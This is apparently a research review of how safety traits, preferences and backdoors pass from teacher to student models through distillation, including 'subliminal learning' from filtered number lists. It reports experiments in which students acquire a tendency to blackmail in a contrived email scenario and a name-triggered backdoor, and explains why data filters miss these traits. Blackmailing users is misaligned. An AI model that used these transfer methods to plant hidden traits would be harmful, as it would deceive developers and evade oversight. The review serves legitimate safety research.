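Reasoning traces cause a similar problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students still produced harmful answers after training on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning behind some of those responses did not identify the request as harmful, went back and forth on whether to help, or included dangerous details, such as the components of a poison, before the refusal. A filter that checks only the final answer would pass all of these responses.

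### Comparing students of different teachers

Most of these experiments have only one teacher, so they can't separate what the student inherited from what fine-tuning did by itself. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used several teachers and found that the students' safety depended on their teacher, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or ability.

*Imprinting* (2026) more directly compares students of the ordinary Qwen3-32B with students of a version that accepts harm. The students, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.1-8B, did not share the teacher's starting weights. In a test where one tool had an openly harmful name, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose that tool more often.

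The two groups still differed after the researchers filtered out divergence tokens, which occur where different teachers would produce different tokens. They also still differed after the researchers had the responses rewritten. Rewriting changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning, so part of the signal is probably in the content of the teacher's responses.

Later training did not reliably remove the difference either. After a round of preference training, which rewards a model for favoring better answers over worse ones, students of the harm-accepting teacher were still less inclined to avoid harm. Fine-tuning on safety data made students comply with more harmful requests and lowered their scores on a general knowledge test.

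### Date confusion, blackmail and distress in Gemini

The most detailed comparison of teachers is *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The paper describes versions of Gemini that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. These versions scored about the same on safety tests as the finished models, which also went through reinforcement learning. Most of the behavior that these tests measure therefore seems to come from pretraining and SFT.

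In June 2026, Google DeepMind's team reported an experiment on three unwanted behaviors that Gemini acquires by the end of SFT:

- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026.
- **Blackmail.** In a contrived scenario, an AI assistant discovers compromising information in emails and can use it as leverage.
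- **Negative emotion.** The user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a grader rates the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

The student was Gemini 3 Flash after pretraining. The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that has none of these behaviors to the same degree. They trained the student on different sets of answers to these prompts. One set was the original answers from Olmo's data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others.

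The student developed date confusion and a tendency to blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but largely did not when trained on Olmo's data for the same prompts. Training on answers from Kimi and GLM confirmed that this difference wasn't a quirk of Olmo's data. Across these teachers, the student's scores tended to rise and fall with the teacher's but matched them only loosely. Students had less date confusion than their teachers but blackmailed more.

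Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts with Olmo's, and then stayed about the same whichever teacher wrote the answers. Gemini trained on Olmo's data also showed significantly more negative emotion than Olmo trained on the same data, so pretraining probably contributes too.

#### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The team then looked for the prompts responsible. An automatic grader found 734 prompts (7.3%) where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 (5.4%) where either answer involved role-play. The date prompts controlled date confusion, and the role-play prompts controlled blackmail.

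| Answers to the 5–7% of matching prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Behavior in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | Present, almost unchanged |

The last two rows are the important ones. Both conditions remove all of Gemini's answers to the matching prompts, but only replacing them with other answers removed the behavior.

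Deleting an example removes its effect on the student's weights but leaves the effects of all the others. If Gemini's answers to the remaining prompts weakly favor doubting the date, nothing counteracts them, whereas a replacement answer that accepts the date would. Deleting every picture of a 3 likewise did not stop the digit student from recognizing 3s. The team points out that replacing an answer changes the model more than deleting it does, so success with replacement does not show that filtering works.

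When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, blackmail also appeared with fewer of Gemini's answers than date confusion, which rose smoothly with Gemini's share. In the case of prompts from a safety dataset that one of the models had refused, 89 of Gemini's answers were enough to increase blackmail.

A low blackmail score can mean that a model isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity, and Olmo almost never noticed it. But the Gemini student trained on Olmo's data noticed it only slightly less often than the others, and it was the least likely to blackmail when it noticed.

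The study is an informal research update, and models graded all three behaviors. The team chose most of its prompt groups by guessing what might matter. A reader of Google DeepMind's post found in a quick test that Google's open Gemma models did not doubt the date much more often than Qwen models did, so this behavior may be less distinctive than the study suggests.

### The follow-up with open models

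In an informal follow-up, an independent researcher repeated the experiment with open-weight models, pairing students with teachers from different families. The researcher trained the students with LoRA on answers to 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo collection. Besides blackmail and negative emotion, the follow-up tested censorship, measured as the share of documented facts that a model actively denied on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre.

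| | Blackmail | Denial of documented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Qwen3.5 9B, about 44% |
| Student before training | Nemotron 3 Super, 4.7% | Llama 3.2 3B, about 1% |
| After training, related prompts deleted | 26.2% | About 35% |
| After training, another model's answers to related prompts | 8.7% | About 5% |

In the blackmail test, deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play made no difference to the blackmail rate, which was 25.8% with all the prompts included. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmails removed most of the effect. This matches the result for Gemini. However, no blackmail transferred when the student was a small Qwen model that had only been pretrained.

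The censorship result is more surprising because the training data contained almost nothing about China. The filter flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples, and even without those 4, the student denied about a third of the facts. To counteract this, the researcher added 660 prompts about China with answers from a more honest model. The same prompts with Qwen's answers raised the denial rate to 48%. The filter covered only China, so the student may have learned to deny facts from Qwen's answers on other political subjects.

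This time, the student's negative emotion depended on its teacher. A Qwen student of Gemma 3 27B, a model prone to distress, scored higher than a student of Llama 3.1, although most of the Gemma student's distress was mild. After the researcher removed every training example that a grader scored 1 or higher out of 10, the Gemma student averaged 0.68. Combining the results of several grading passes removed nearly twice as many examples but lowered the average only to 0.63.

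The two studies therefore conflict on whether this trait comes from the teacher. The follow-up used a different student and a teacher known for showing distress, and either change could explain the conflict.

### Why filtering fails

The simplest explanation is that the filter misses mild traces of a trait. An answer can be slightly defeatist or slightly suspicious of a date without any grader flagging it, and thousands of such answers can teach the student a clear habit. A filter can also miss text that leads to the bad behavior indirectly. The Gemini team suspects that the student learned from Gemini to commit fully to a role, and so played a blackmailer in the blackmail scenario. The role-play would then be visible in the text, but a filter for blackmail would not catch it.

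Another explanation is that the student infers a persona. Its pretraining text came from many kinds of writers, and fine-tuning makes it write more like whichever kind best fits the teacher's answers. If cheerful, compliant, list-making answers usually come from a character who also has some other trait, the student may acquire that trait without seeing an example of it. Deleting the examples of one trait would make little difference, because the remaining answers would still fit the same character.

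Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found some support for this in Olmo 3. They scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples for their likely contribution to each of seven behaviors, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples included a statement that the user's feelings were valid, or something similar, yet removing the top 10% did not reduce how often the model produced such statements. Training on programming problems alone also produced most of the behaviors, at least weakly.

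The filters worked when the harmful behavior came from a narrow set of examples. In a control experiment, researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model used as a judge flagged 97% of the risky examples, and removing everything it flagged cut the rate of harmful answers from 18.7% to zero. Removing half the data at random cut the rate only to 13.9%.

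Refusal was also easy to filter out of Olmo. It did not appear in the model trained only on programming problems, but it returned when Rosser and Lee added the examples they had identified. This is consistent with distilled students becoming less safe, since a behavior that depends on particular examples disappears when the training data lacks them.

Much of Olmo's other behavior may not come from its teachers. Before fine-tuning, Olmo had already trained on text resembling an assistant's answers, so almost any fine-tuning might bring out the same habits. Earlier training can't explain date confusion or blackmail in Gemini, because the same pretrained student mostly lacked them when trained on a different teacher's answers to the same prompts.

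The persona explanation also has limits. Gemini's three behaviors responded differently to the same changes, which is evidence against a single "Gemini" character causing all three. The open-model researcher tested a narrower version, in which the Qwen student becomes distressed because it believes it is Gemma. When the researcher removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models, the student no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as distressed. It could still have adopted Gemma's character without the name.

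Underspecification, the third explanation, doesn't require the training data to contain the trait in any form. *narrow finetuning is different* points out that the loss doesn't cover behavior outside the training distribution. If no training example shows how to respond to a user who keeps saying "wrong", the student falls back on its pretraining, and filtering the data can't change that. This could explain why negative emotion in Gemini depended more on the prompts and the pretrained model than on the teacher. It explains date confusion less well, because that depended on who wrote the answers.

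### The argument against subliminal learning

The Gemini team also considered subliminal learning as an explanation, and thinks its results are evidence against it. The team associates subliminal learning with a shared initialization, but the traits transferred even though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The team would also expect subliminal learning to transfer traits more uniformly, and the students' scores only loosely matched their teachers' scores.

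The argument is good evidence against any mechanism that requires shared weights, but weaker evidence against hidden statistical signals in general, because a Pythia student learned Llama's meaningless watermark from sampled text without sharing Llama's weights. Still, the results of both studies can be explained without such a signal. The students read thousands of ordinary answers from their teachers, which included opinions, role-play and dates, and a few hundred answers from another model on related prompts were enough to remove most of the blackmail. The number sequences used in other experiments can carry far less meaning of this kind.

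## Traits passed on through filtered samples

A student can acquire its teacher's favorite animal from lists of numbers, even though the lists contain no opinions, role-play or dates to imitate. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 in the paper that introduced subliminal learning, and several groups have since repeated the experiment with open-weight models.

### The number-sequence experiment

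In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used the setup described earlier, in which a system prompt gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a favorite animal, here cats, before it continues lists of numbers. They discarded answers in the wrong format and also had Claude Haiku 4.5 reject lists that might allude to cats, for instance through the number 9 (nine lives) or the sequence 99, 97, 116 (the character codes for "cat").

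They then fine-tuned the student, a copy without the prompt, on 10,000 filtered lists and asked it 50 questions about its favorite animal. The share of answers naming cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%, averaged over six runs. The runs varied a lot, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 49% to 86%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran the same kind of experiment with a control. A student trained on number lists from a teacher prompted to love cats named cats in 91.1% of its answers. A student trained on lists from the same model without the cat prompt did so in 2.9%, about the same as the 3.1% before training. So fine-tuning on numbers doesn't by itself make the model prefer cats.

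The effect depends heavily on the student's starting weights. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's lists, the rate for cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. They found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a weak effect across model families, using a million lists from a Qwen teacher. After training on these lists, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A shared initialization therefore makes transfer much stronger but may not be necessary.

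Watermarks passed more easily between model families, but a student can reproduce a watermark just by copying which tokens are common. To pick up a preference for cats from numbers, it also needs an internal connection between those numbers and cats, and a separately pretrained model is unlikely to have the same connection as its teacher.

Even when the teacher and student share an initialization, the trait often fails to transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. It found no transfer of a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans.

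### Learning digits from outputs that name no class

The student that learned to recognize 3s without seeing any still received a target for 3 with every image. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reproduces an experiment by Cloud and colleagues that withholds those targets too.

Kitkana and Arora used a network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that don't stand for anything. The teacher learned from labeled digits, using only the ten class outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's probabilities over the three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random static. It never received a digit, a label or a target for any class. When tested on real digits, the student's class outputs were right 55.3% of the time on average over 100 runs, with individual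 runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

The extra outputs contain information about digits because they use the same hidden layers as the class outputs. Suppose a teacher network has one hidden unit, which multiplies its input by a weight of 1. The class output is twice the hidden value, and the extra output is three times it. Training on labels, which uses only the class output, raises the hidden weight to 1.5, so for an input of 1, the extra output rises from 3 to 4.5. A student starts with the same weights and adjusts only the hidden one. To match the teacher's extra output of 4.5, it must raise that weight to 1.5, which also raises its class output to 3, the same as the teacher's.

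If a different student's extra output is −3 times the hidden value, it has to change its hidden weight to −1.5 to match 4.5, which makes its class output −3. It matches the teacher's extra output exactly but learns the opposite of what the teacher learned.

Li and colleagues tested this with a network that had one hidden layer.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
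| Same starting weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |
| Same starting weights, only the weights into the extra outputs trained | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |

Almost all the learning took place in the hidden layer, and it required the student and teacher to have the same starting weights. Stanton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a shared initialization made no difference to fidelity. Their students had targets for every class, so they could learn the task from those whatever their starting weights.

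#### Why matching the teacher reduces the digit loss

Li and colleagues explain the result with a calculation for very short training, which is simplest to state in terms of the weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the digit loss at the shared starting weights, and let $J$ contain the slopes of the extra outputs with respect to every weight, measured on static. One training step of size $\eta_T$ moves the teacher's weights by $-\eta_T g$, which changes its extra outputs by about $-\eta_T Jg$. One student step of size $\eta$ toward those outputs moves the student's weights by $-\eta\eta_T J^\top Jg$. The student's digit loss therefore changes by about

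$$g^\top\left(-\eta\eta_T J^\top J g\right) = -\eta\eta_T \|Jg\|^2 \le 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation the step can't increase the digit loss, even though the student gets information about digits only through the teacher. If the student and teacher start with different weights, the gap between their extra outputs comes mostly from their random starting points. The two factors of $Jg$ then no longer match, so the step could increase the digit loss.

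$J$ has one row for each extra output, so a network with few extra outputs passes on little of $g$. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose steeply as they increased the number of extra outputs from one to ten, then leveled off, peaking at about 83%. Static also worked better than real digits, whereas the teacher's own training images worked best in the earlier experiments on ordinary distillation. Li and colleagues think static activates a wider range of hidden features.

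The guarantee covers only one small step by each model, so Kitkana and Arora checked what happens over a full training run of about 300 steps. On 78% of steps, the gradient for matching the extra outputs pointed partly in the same direction as the gradient for recognizing digits. The average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, but that is about four times the typical size for two random directions in a network with 270,000 weights.

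When Kitkana and Arora removed this shared component from every step where it helped, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the small overlap matters. But they did not change the harmful steps, where the two gradients conflicted, so the drop probably overstates how much of the learning came from the shared component.

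### How numbers can teach a preference

In a language model, almost any text can serve the same purpose as the extra outputs. The cat prompt changes the teacher's activations, which slightly changes which digits it writes. Zur and colleagues suggested that certain number tokens are "entangled" with certain animals, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of, say, "087". But according to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that a preference still transferred to students trained only on tokens that were not entangled.

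Schrodi and colleagues instead attributed the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different digits. Nief and colleagues report that masking these tokens in the loss eliminated the effect.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text. Blank and colleagues looked for what the student learns from it. They measured the difference that the cat prompt makes to the teacher's internal activations $h$, averaged over many number prompts $x$:

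$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

A direction like this is called a steering vector when someone adds it to a model's activations to change its behavior. Blank and colleagues removed the cat prompt and added this vector to the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, and the teacher's students still came to prefer cats. When the researchers kept the prompt but removed the vector, nearly all the transfer disappeared.

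Fine-tuning had also shifted the student's activations in a direction close to the teacher's. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the student's new preference, but not all of it, so the steering vector does not fully explain the preference.

The student can learn this vector from lists of numbers because the vector helps predict the numbers. Adding half the teacher's vector to the original model lowered its loss on the cat-loving teacher's lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token. With the cat prompt instead, the loss was about 0.586, so adding the vector produced roughly a third of the prompt's improvement. A constant shift in the activations helps predict many tokens, so even a faint signal can add up.

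On this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats and also changes the digits it generates in ways unrelated to the meaning of "cat". A filter removes only the mentions of cats, so a student that learns the vector from its effect on the digits also starts talking about cats. In another model, the same concept has different accidental effects on digits, which would explain why transfer between model families is so weak.

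*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested whether the connection is accidental by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the transfer stronger, whereas it should have weakened it if the numbers carried the preference through meaningful associations.

The steering account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Blank and colleagues found that preferences failed to transfer through numbers for animals whose steering vectors worked poorly, including rabbits and frogs. But Feng and colleagues later transferred preferences for both animals in the same Qwen model, with a lower LoRA rank and a carefully chosen learning rate. A weak steering vector may therefore make transfer harder without preventing it.

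The account also does not cover the digit classifier. When Blank and colleagues let a digit student change only its biases, which add a constant to each unit as a steering vector does, its accuracy stayed close to 10%.

### The dispute over training methods

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. The rank of a LoRA update limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. When the teacher loved wolves, the student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training at rank 32, but in only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64.

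Feng and colleagues dispute both conclusions. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

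They explain this as an effect of regularization. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorize individual lists, whereas a more constrained student has to find a simple change that explains all of them, and the teacher's preference is such a change. In their experiments, rank-256 students trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference, but with a penalty that kept the LoRA weights small, about 79% of their answers named cats. Training high-rank students for 40 passes on the same 10,000 lists helped less than training them for two passes on 25,800 different lists.

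However, for each rank, they reported the learning rate that gave the most transfer, whereas a developer would normally choose the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. When Feng and colleagues chose by held-out loss, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred best at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank.

Studies also disagree on whether transfer depends on the optimizer. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam scale the steps separately for each weight. Blank and colleagues found that SGD did not transfer the preference, even when it reached the same training loss as Adam. They traced this to a small share of the LoRA weights, whose very large gradients masked the signal. Feng and colleagues did get transfer with SGD, using 100,000 different lists and a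 very high learning rate. SGD failed with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps, while Adam succeeded. Adaptive optimizers therefore seem to reduce the data needed but are not essential.

#### The same prompt in training and testing

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the system prompt. They tested Qwen with its default prompt, which identifies it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. They also tested it with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, and with no system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers naming wolves.

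| Prompt in fine-tuning | Prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | None | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Calling the model ChatGPT in both fine-tuning and testing raised the rate at rank 8 from 20.8% to 97.9%, so the best rank depends on the prompt as well as the animal. Using different prompts in fine-tuning and testing removed most of the effect.

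The student's preference apparently becomes tied to text that appears in every training example. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect when they applied the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and very little when they applied it everywhere else. Without a system prompt, the chat template's markers played the same role. A developer who tests a student under only one prompt could therefore miss a preference that appears under another.

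### Skills, backdoors and ordinary prose

Subliminal learning can transfer skills as well as preferences for animals. Feng and colleagues repeated two experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. In one, they fine-tuned a teacher to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 10% to 93%, and trained students on its answers to ordinary instructions. The students became better at counting letters than controls trained on the original model's answers, although their training data contained no counting questions.

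In the other experiment, the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained to match its full next-token probabilities on lists of numbers acquired the backdoor too. It transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and did not transfer under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues suggest that more complex traits need a somewhat higher rank.

Filtering is harder when the teacher writes prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for something, such as Catholicism, answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to it. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 answers that passed the filter. After they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different model, students named Catholicism about half as often at rank 1. So part of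 this transfer came from meaning that the original filter missed. The same may have happened with Gemini's students.

### Random numbers without a teacher

The teacher doesn't have to write the training data. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also studied, the data consists of existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The teacher only scores each pair by how much a system prompt $s$, such as one about loving owls, would shift it toward the preferred answer $r^+$ over the rejected answer $r^-$:

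$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+\,|\,p,s)}{\pi(r^-\,|\,p,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+\,|\,p)}{\pi(r^-\,|\,p)}$$

Here $p$ is the question and $\pi$ gives the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference, even though the teacher generated none of the answers.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary research note from November, Long and Paulo (2026) went further by using no teacher with the target preference. They answered about 20,000 prompts asking for more numbers with random numbers from 0 to 999, each equally likely. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on this data and used the resulting model to estimate how training on each number in each list would affect the model's preference for a given animal.

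The estimate compares two gradients. If $Q$ is a loss that falls as the model comes to prefer elephants over other animals, and $\ell_t$ is the loss on one number, a training step of size $\eta$ on that number changes $Q$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla Q \cdot \nabla \ell_t$$

Numbers with a positive dot product push the model toward elephants, and the others push it away. Long and Paulo masked the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against the target animal, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The table gives the percentage of answers naming each animal, averaged over five runs for the trained models.

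| Target animal | Before training | After training with numbers masked |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17 | 80 |
| Cat | 2 | 54 |
| Lion | 13 | 47 |
| Wolf | 4 | 45 |

Masking numbers at random left the rate for elephants at about 18% to 21%. Masking the numbers that favored elephants reduced it almost to zero. The rates for animals that the model rarely chose, such as snakes and orangutans, rose only to about 6% to 8%.

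The numbers were generated at random but selected using gradients, which is how the information about elephants enters the data. Information enters the same way when dataset distillation optimizes images for their effect on a network. Selection can change what a student learns even when the numbers are random. If someone masked the same 270 of the 1,000 possible numbers everywhere, each remaining number would make up one in 730 of the training targets instead of one in 1,000. The student would then learn a biased distribution, much as if a biased teacher had written the lists.

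The effect did not depend on a few special tokens. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their estimated influence and masked one tenth of them at a time. The rate for elephants was 1% when they masked the most favorable tenth and rose steadily to 50% when they masked the least favorable. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed. Scores from the original model, before any training on numbers, raised the rate only to 25–28%. Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works.

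## How far dark knowledge anticipates trait transfer

None of the older experiments tried to pass on a favorite animal through lists of numbers, but together they support most of an argument that it should be possible. The argument has four premises:

1. A change in a teacher's disposition alters its outputs on unrelated inputs.
2. The alteration survives sampling and filtering.
3. A student that fits those outputs moves toward the teacher's function.
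4. Movement on unrelated inputs changes the student's behavior on the inputs that matter.

The older evidence is weakest for the last step, because the earlier students had a kind of help that students trained on numbers lack.

### From a disposition to unrelated outputs

The best early evidence comes from Jagielski and colleagues, who could detect a single training photograph, of a red parrot, from the teacher's predictions on other pictures. But those pictures had similar red hues, whereas a list of numbers has no such obvious similarity to a trait like a liking for cats.

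But a language model can hardly separate the two. Its last layer computes the logit of token $k$ as $w_k^\top h$, where $h$ is a vector of activations and $w_k$ is that token's vector of weights. In their 2025 blog post *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues point out that a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens while $h$ has only thousands of entries, so the model can't make every token's $w_k$ orthogonal to all the others.

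Suppose the lists $w_k$ have length 1 and point in random directions in 4,000 dimensions. The cosine between two of them is then typically about $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.016. If $h$ moves along the direction for "owl" until that logit rises by 5, the logit of a typical number token moves up or down by about 0.08, which changes its odds by about 8%. That is a larger change than the shift from 0.30 to 0.31 in the earlier example.

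Zur and colleagues found such side effects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the system prompt told the model to love the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. For most animals, a teacher that loved the animal also included the numbers linked with it in its lists more often than other teachers did. A preference can also transfer without these tokens, so there must be other routes, but the premise requires only one. Some routes probably depend on accidental details of the weights, since the random noise added in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

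### From outputs to filtered samples

Before 2025, the best evidence that a student model can learn a meaningless bias from sampled text came from watermarks. A Pythia student learned to reproduce Llama's watermark from sampled text, and Alpaca learned a watermark even after refusals were filtered out.

A watermark is much stronger than a natural trait is likely to be, so sampling noise could hide the natural trait's weaker signal. Zur and colleagues think a large dataset makes up for this. They cite Behrens and Zdeborová, whose students recovered memorized labels from soft targets, and suggest that 30,000 sampled examples leak the same kind of information. When they had GPT-4.1 nano write its lists using only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely tokens therefore carried some, but not all, of the signal.

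In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the signal lies in number frequencies alone. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model, the teacher, to prefer an animal, had it write 10,000 lists and counted how often each number came first. They then took lists written by the original model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those counts. The new lists did not preserve the teacher's ordering or its responses to particular prompts, yet they produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's own lists. In OLMo models, the share was only 5% to 36%.

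In Pythia, the preference behaves much like a watermark that uses the same green list at every position, which is the kind students learn most easily. A developer who knew the original model's number frequencies could probably remove this part of the signal by resampling the lists to match them, although nobody could find it by reading one list at a time. Resampling would remove less of the signal in larger chat models. According to Tang and colleagues, shuffling the numbers across a teacher's answers sharply reduced the transfer in earlier experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, so the signal there depends more on context.

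### From fitting the outputs to resembling the teacher

Phuong and Lampert proved in 2019 that a linear student given enough soft labels can copy all of its teacher's weights. Deep students match their teachers much less closely, and Stanton and colleagues concluded that distillation often transfers very limited knowledge. If a student can't match its teacher on the task it is trained for, it seems unlikely to pick up the teacher's preferences.

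But a student in the number experiments has far less to learn than Stanton and colleagues' students, which had to learn a whole classifier. When the teacher is a model prompted to love cats, the student starts as the same model without that prompt. The two already agree on almost everything, so the student only has to learn the remaining difference.

If that difference is small, the analysis of linear models applies to it. Suppose fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by changing the shared starting weights by $\Delta$. The teacher's output for an input $x$ then changes by about $j(x)^\top \Delta$, where $j(x)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. A student that changes the same starting weights by $\delta$ matches the teacher when

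$$j(x)^\top \delta = j(x)^\top \Delta \quad \text{for every training input } x$$

These are the equations for copying a linear teacher, with $\Delta$ in place of the teacher's weights. If there are too few inputs to determine $\Delta$, gradient descent finds $\delta = P\Delta$, the part of $\Delta$ that lies in the directions the inputs cover. Since

$$\delta^\top \Delta = \|P\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

the student ends up at least as close to the teacher as it began.

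*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for a single training step from shared weights. Over many steps, the approximation can break down. That may be why Stanton and colleagues' students gained no advantage from a shared initialization, since they trained for a long time and probably ended far from their starting weights.

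Fine-tuned language models seem to stay close enough. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, and the students still learned to imitate the steering. The students' behavior changed recognizably only when the vector had a clear meaning for the model. A student can therefore move toward its teacher without acquiring any trait that a person would notice.

### From unrelated inputs to the trait

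The students that learned to recognize digits from static or pictures of clothing are the main earlier evidence that training on unrelated inputs can change relevant behavior. The linear calculation shows that such training can also shift a trait in the opposite direction from the teacher's. Suppose a model has two weights, and its output on every training input depends equally on both, so the targets depend only on the sum of the teacher's two changes. If the teacher's weights change by 2 and −1, the student's weights each change by 0.5. A trait that depends on the first weight gets stronger in both models, but one that depends on the second gets weaker in the teacher and stronger in the student, even though the student fits its training data perfectly.

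The student is sure to move in the right direction only in special cases, such as the single small steps in the earlier digit calculation. Real teachers train for many steps or are just given a prompt, so it isn't surprising that many preferences fail to transfer.

The older students also had the advantage of targets that gave a probability for every digit, so a network could learn what a 3 was whatever its starting weights. In the digit experiment with extra outputs, none of the targets correspond to a digit, and Li and colleagues call a shared initialization a strict prerequisite. If they are right, we can learn little about this kind of transfer from students whose starting weights were unrelated to the teacher's.

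Brockers and colleagues found a narrower requirement, that the teacher and student share the weights into their outputs. They used a digit network with two hidden layers and gave parts of the student new random weights before training it on static. When they replaced the weights in both hidden layers, the student learned less but still recognized digits, provided it had enough extra outputs. Replacing the weights into the extra outputs strongly suppressed this learning, and replacing the weights into the class outputs left accuracy at chance. Even a convolutional student learned from a fully connected teacher when the two shared only the weights into their outputs.

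These results fit Li and colleagues' if their student with different starting weights also had different output weights, which seems likely. In the earlier example with one hidden unit, a student with the teacher's output weights has to reach the teacher's hidden weight, whatever hidden weight it starts with, and this makes its class output correct too. The student that learned the opposite had a different weight into the extra output.

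A language model has a single output layer for all its tokens. Brockers and colleagues suggest that number tokens could act as the extra outputs and animal names as the classes, but they tested only networks that classify digits.

#### Language models with different starting weights

Tang and colleagues tested the requirement in language models. They paired Pythia models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The teachers preferred an animal and wrote lists of numbers. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and how much those students gained over their own controls.

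| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Weights before pretraining, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not weights before pretraining | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

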